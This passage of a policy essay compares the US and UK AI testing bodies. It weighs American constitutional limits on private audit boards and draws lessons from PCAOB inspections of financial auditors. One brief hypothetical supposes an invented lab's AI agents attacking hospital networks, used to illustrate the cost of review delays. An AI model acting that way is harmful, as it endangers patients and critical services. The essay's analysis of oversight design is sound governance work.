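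These numbers make it doubtful that CAISI could examine every frontier release thoroughly, let alone the models that labs use internally. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI's budget hasn't changed for three fiscal years. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more at a company. The House bill would raise the budget to $20 million, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets. With that budget and 200 staff, the low end of the range Stein and colleagues suggest, CAISI would have $500,000 per person, including computing costs, which seems workable.

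Results so far also favour the British. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Many people in Washington consider CAISI's technical staff among the best in government, and it may have reported some weaknesses privately, but it's hard to give it credit for findings that nobody outside government can see.

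More money wouldn't immediately fix the weaknesses in testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that a test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role is left for government testers when the administration also encourages labs to hire their own evaluators.

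Representative Josh Gottheimer argues for mandatory government reviews partly on the grounds that outside testers lack capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill he introduced in November would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine the most powerful models for up to 60 days before release.

The NSA is far bigger than CAISI and already handles secrets, so using it to test for cyberattacks would be sensible. The agency is less suited to telling the public how safe a model is. Like OpenAI's blueprint, the bill would let a lab release its model if the government missed the deadline.

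Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that a small public tester such as AISI could instead develop shared testing software and help write the requirements for auditors. The UK's national accreditation service could then certify firms that met them. In that role, AISI would keep much of its value even if a lab or the White House cut off its access to new models. CAISI could do the same, though someone would still have to examine the models.

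### What American courts allow

A statute could protect an audit body from politicians, or give a private body real power over companies, but American constitutional law limits both.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a small Nevada accounting firm and a campaign group argued that the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, was unconstitutional. The board had criticised the firm. The SEC could remove board members only for serious failings, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck out the board members' protection, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will, but it left the board's powers unchanged.

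Congress therefore couldn't give an AI board the same two layers of protection from removal. Even a single layer looks unreliable, since in 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies whom Congress had tried to protect, at least while their lawsuits continued. Calling the board private wouldn't help either. The statute describes the PCAOB as a private nonprofit, but the Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes.

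*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned FINRA, the brokers' regulator that SAFA's founders have taken as a model. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop certain practices. It then accused the firm of violating the order more than 35,000 times and began a fast procedure that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so winning at the SEC later would have been of little use.

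A federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body can't exercise this much government power without prior supervision. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. The court allowed FINRA to continue the hearing, which one judge would have stopped, and didn't decide Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's whole structure was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

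These limits wouldn't affect SAFA while membership was voluntary, because its power would come from its members' consent. They would matter if Congress later made membership compulsory, as people who want to build SAFA first and legislate afterwards hope it will. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A lab outside SAFA could cite that case if Congress forced it to follow rules written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

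The limits still allow a private body under proper supervision. In June 2025 the Court upheld, by six votes to three, a telephone subsidy funded by a compulsory levy on telecoms companies. A private nonprofit helps run the scheme, but a federal agency makes the final decisions. An AI audit body could have the same structure, with a levy on frontier developers and a public agency that approves its rules and reviews its penalties.

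The main drawback of requiring a review before any penalty takes effect would be delay. If an auditor found that the invented lab's agents had begun to attack hospital networks, the review could take weeks. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency itself issue a short-term emergency order, which a court could quickly review. This would bring back some of the danger of political abuse, but it would be safer than letting the attacks continue during the longer review.

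### Evidence from the inspection of financial auditors

The PCAOB is the best evidence that public oversight can improve private audits. Under the system it replaced in 2002, audit firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report around the time Enron collapsed.

The PCAOB inspects the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its conclusion. The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but it publishes criticisms of a firm's quality controls only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems within a year. This gives firms a reason to be frank with inspectors and to fix the problems. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

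Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States has to register with the PCAOB and accept inspections, even if the firm is based abroad. But some governments, including China's and for a time several in Europe, wouldn't let American inspectors in. So among the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some could expect an inspection and others couldn't, though all worked under the same American rules. Lamoreaux compared the two groups before and after the inspections began.

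Auditors who were open to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. They also reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed less sign of manipulated profits. Before the inspection programme, they hadn't differed on these measures from auditors who weren't open to inspection, which makes it less likely that they had been better all along.

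The study's evidence is limited because governments didn't refuse access at random, so countries that kept inspectors out may have changed in other ways at the same time. The measures are also indirect. An auditor who fears criticism may add warnings to protect itself, and more warnings don't prove that investors lost less money. Still, the comparison is unusually relevant to AI because every auditor in it was private and paid by its client. Public inspection seems to have improved their work without replacing them or changing who paid.

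The board's later dealings with China show that a government can back an auditor with threats no private association could make. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares if China kept refusing inspections. China let the inspectors in two years later, and they found serious faults in seven of the first eight audits they examined. Hassabis's plan to test foreign models before anyone sells them in the United States could put similar pressure on a foreign lab that earns enough money there for access to matter.

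Public inspection also has drawbacks. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law, according to research by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox. They found that the departing firms were worse than those that stayed, so investors may have benefited, but AI has too few auditors to lose many. The board's inspection plans have also leaked to a firm it inspected. Staff who moved from the board to KPMG helped KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, in a settlement that also covered cheating in training exams. AI assessors and labs recruit from the same small group of people, so a secret model test could easily leak in the same way.

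Inspections haven't made bad audits rare, either. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. It picks risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower.

In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The board's chair resigned in July at the request of the new head of the SEC. In January 2026 the SEC named a new chair and three other new members to the five-person board. The board's 2026 budget was about 9% lower than its 2025 budget. An election could therefore still threaten a board with a statute, its own levy and more than 20 years of inspections. But its inspections continued, and abolishing it required an act of Congress, whereas CAISI stopped publishing without one.

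### Which failures come from the state

Most of what went wrong with PIP and Boeing came from weakly designed oversight. TÜV Rheinland didn't need to announce every visit, and the FAA didn't need to hand over the assessment of a new flight-control system. Private schemes can make the same mistakes. The chemical industry's outside auditors also approved management systems without requiring a particular result, and no government had told them to. State backing gave the PIP and Boeing checks credibility, which made patients and passengers less suspicious. A licensing law for AI auditors could limit this effect by requiring every certificate to list what the auditor didn't test, in words a customer could understand.

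CAISI's lack of staff and money is a political choice. Britain has a smaller economy and lacks most of the leading labs, but it chose to give its own body more of both. Any public auditor depends on politicians to keep funding it unless a levy pays for it, and even the levy-funded PCAOB needs the SEC to approve its budget.

State backing itself exposes an auditor to political control and constitutional limits. A president who can supervise an audit body can also pressure it, and American courts require some supervision. Good design can only slow the pressure and make it more visible, for example by requiring the president's appointees to give written reasons when they overrule a finding.

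The best protection is probably to let more than one organisation see the evidence. Licensed private auditors with a legal right to publish could still report their findings if an administration silenced CAISI. If a lab softened one of those reports, a public inspector could read the original. The White House and the lab might sometimes want to hide the same finding, but they would have to silence two organisations with different funders.
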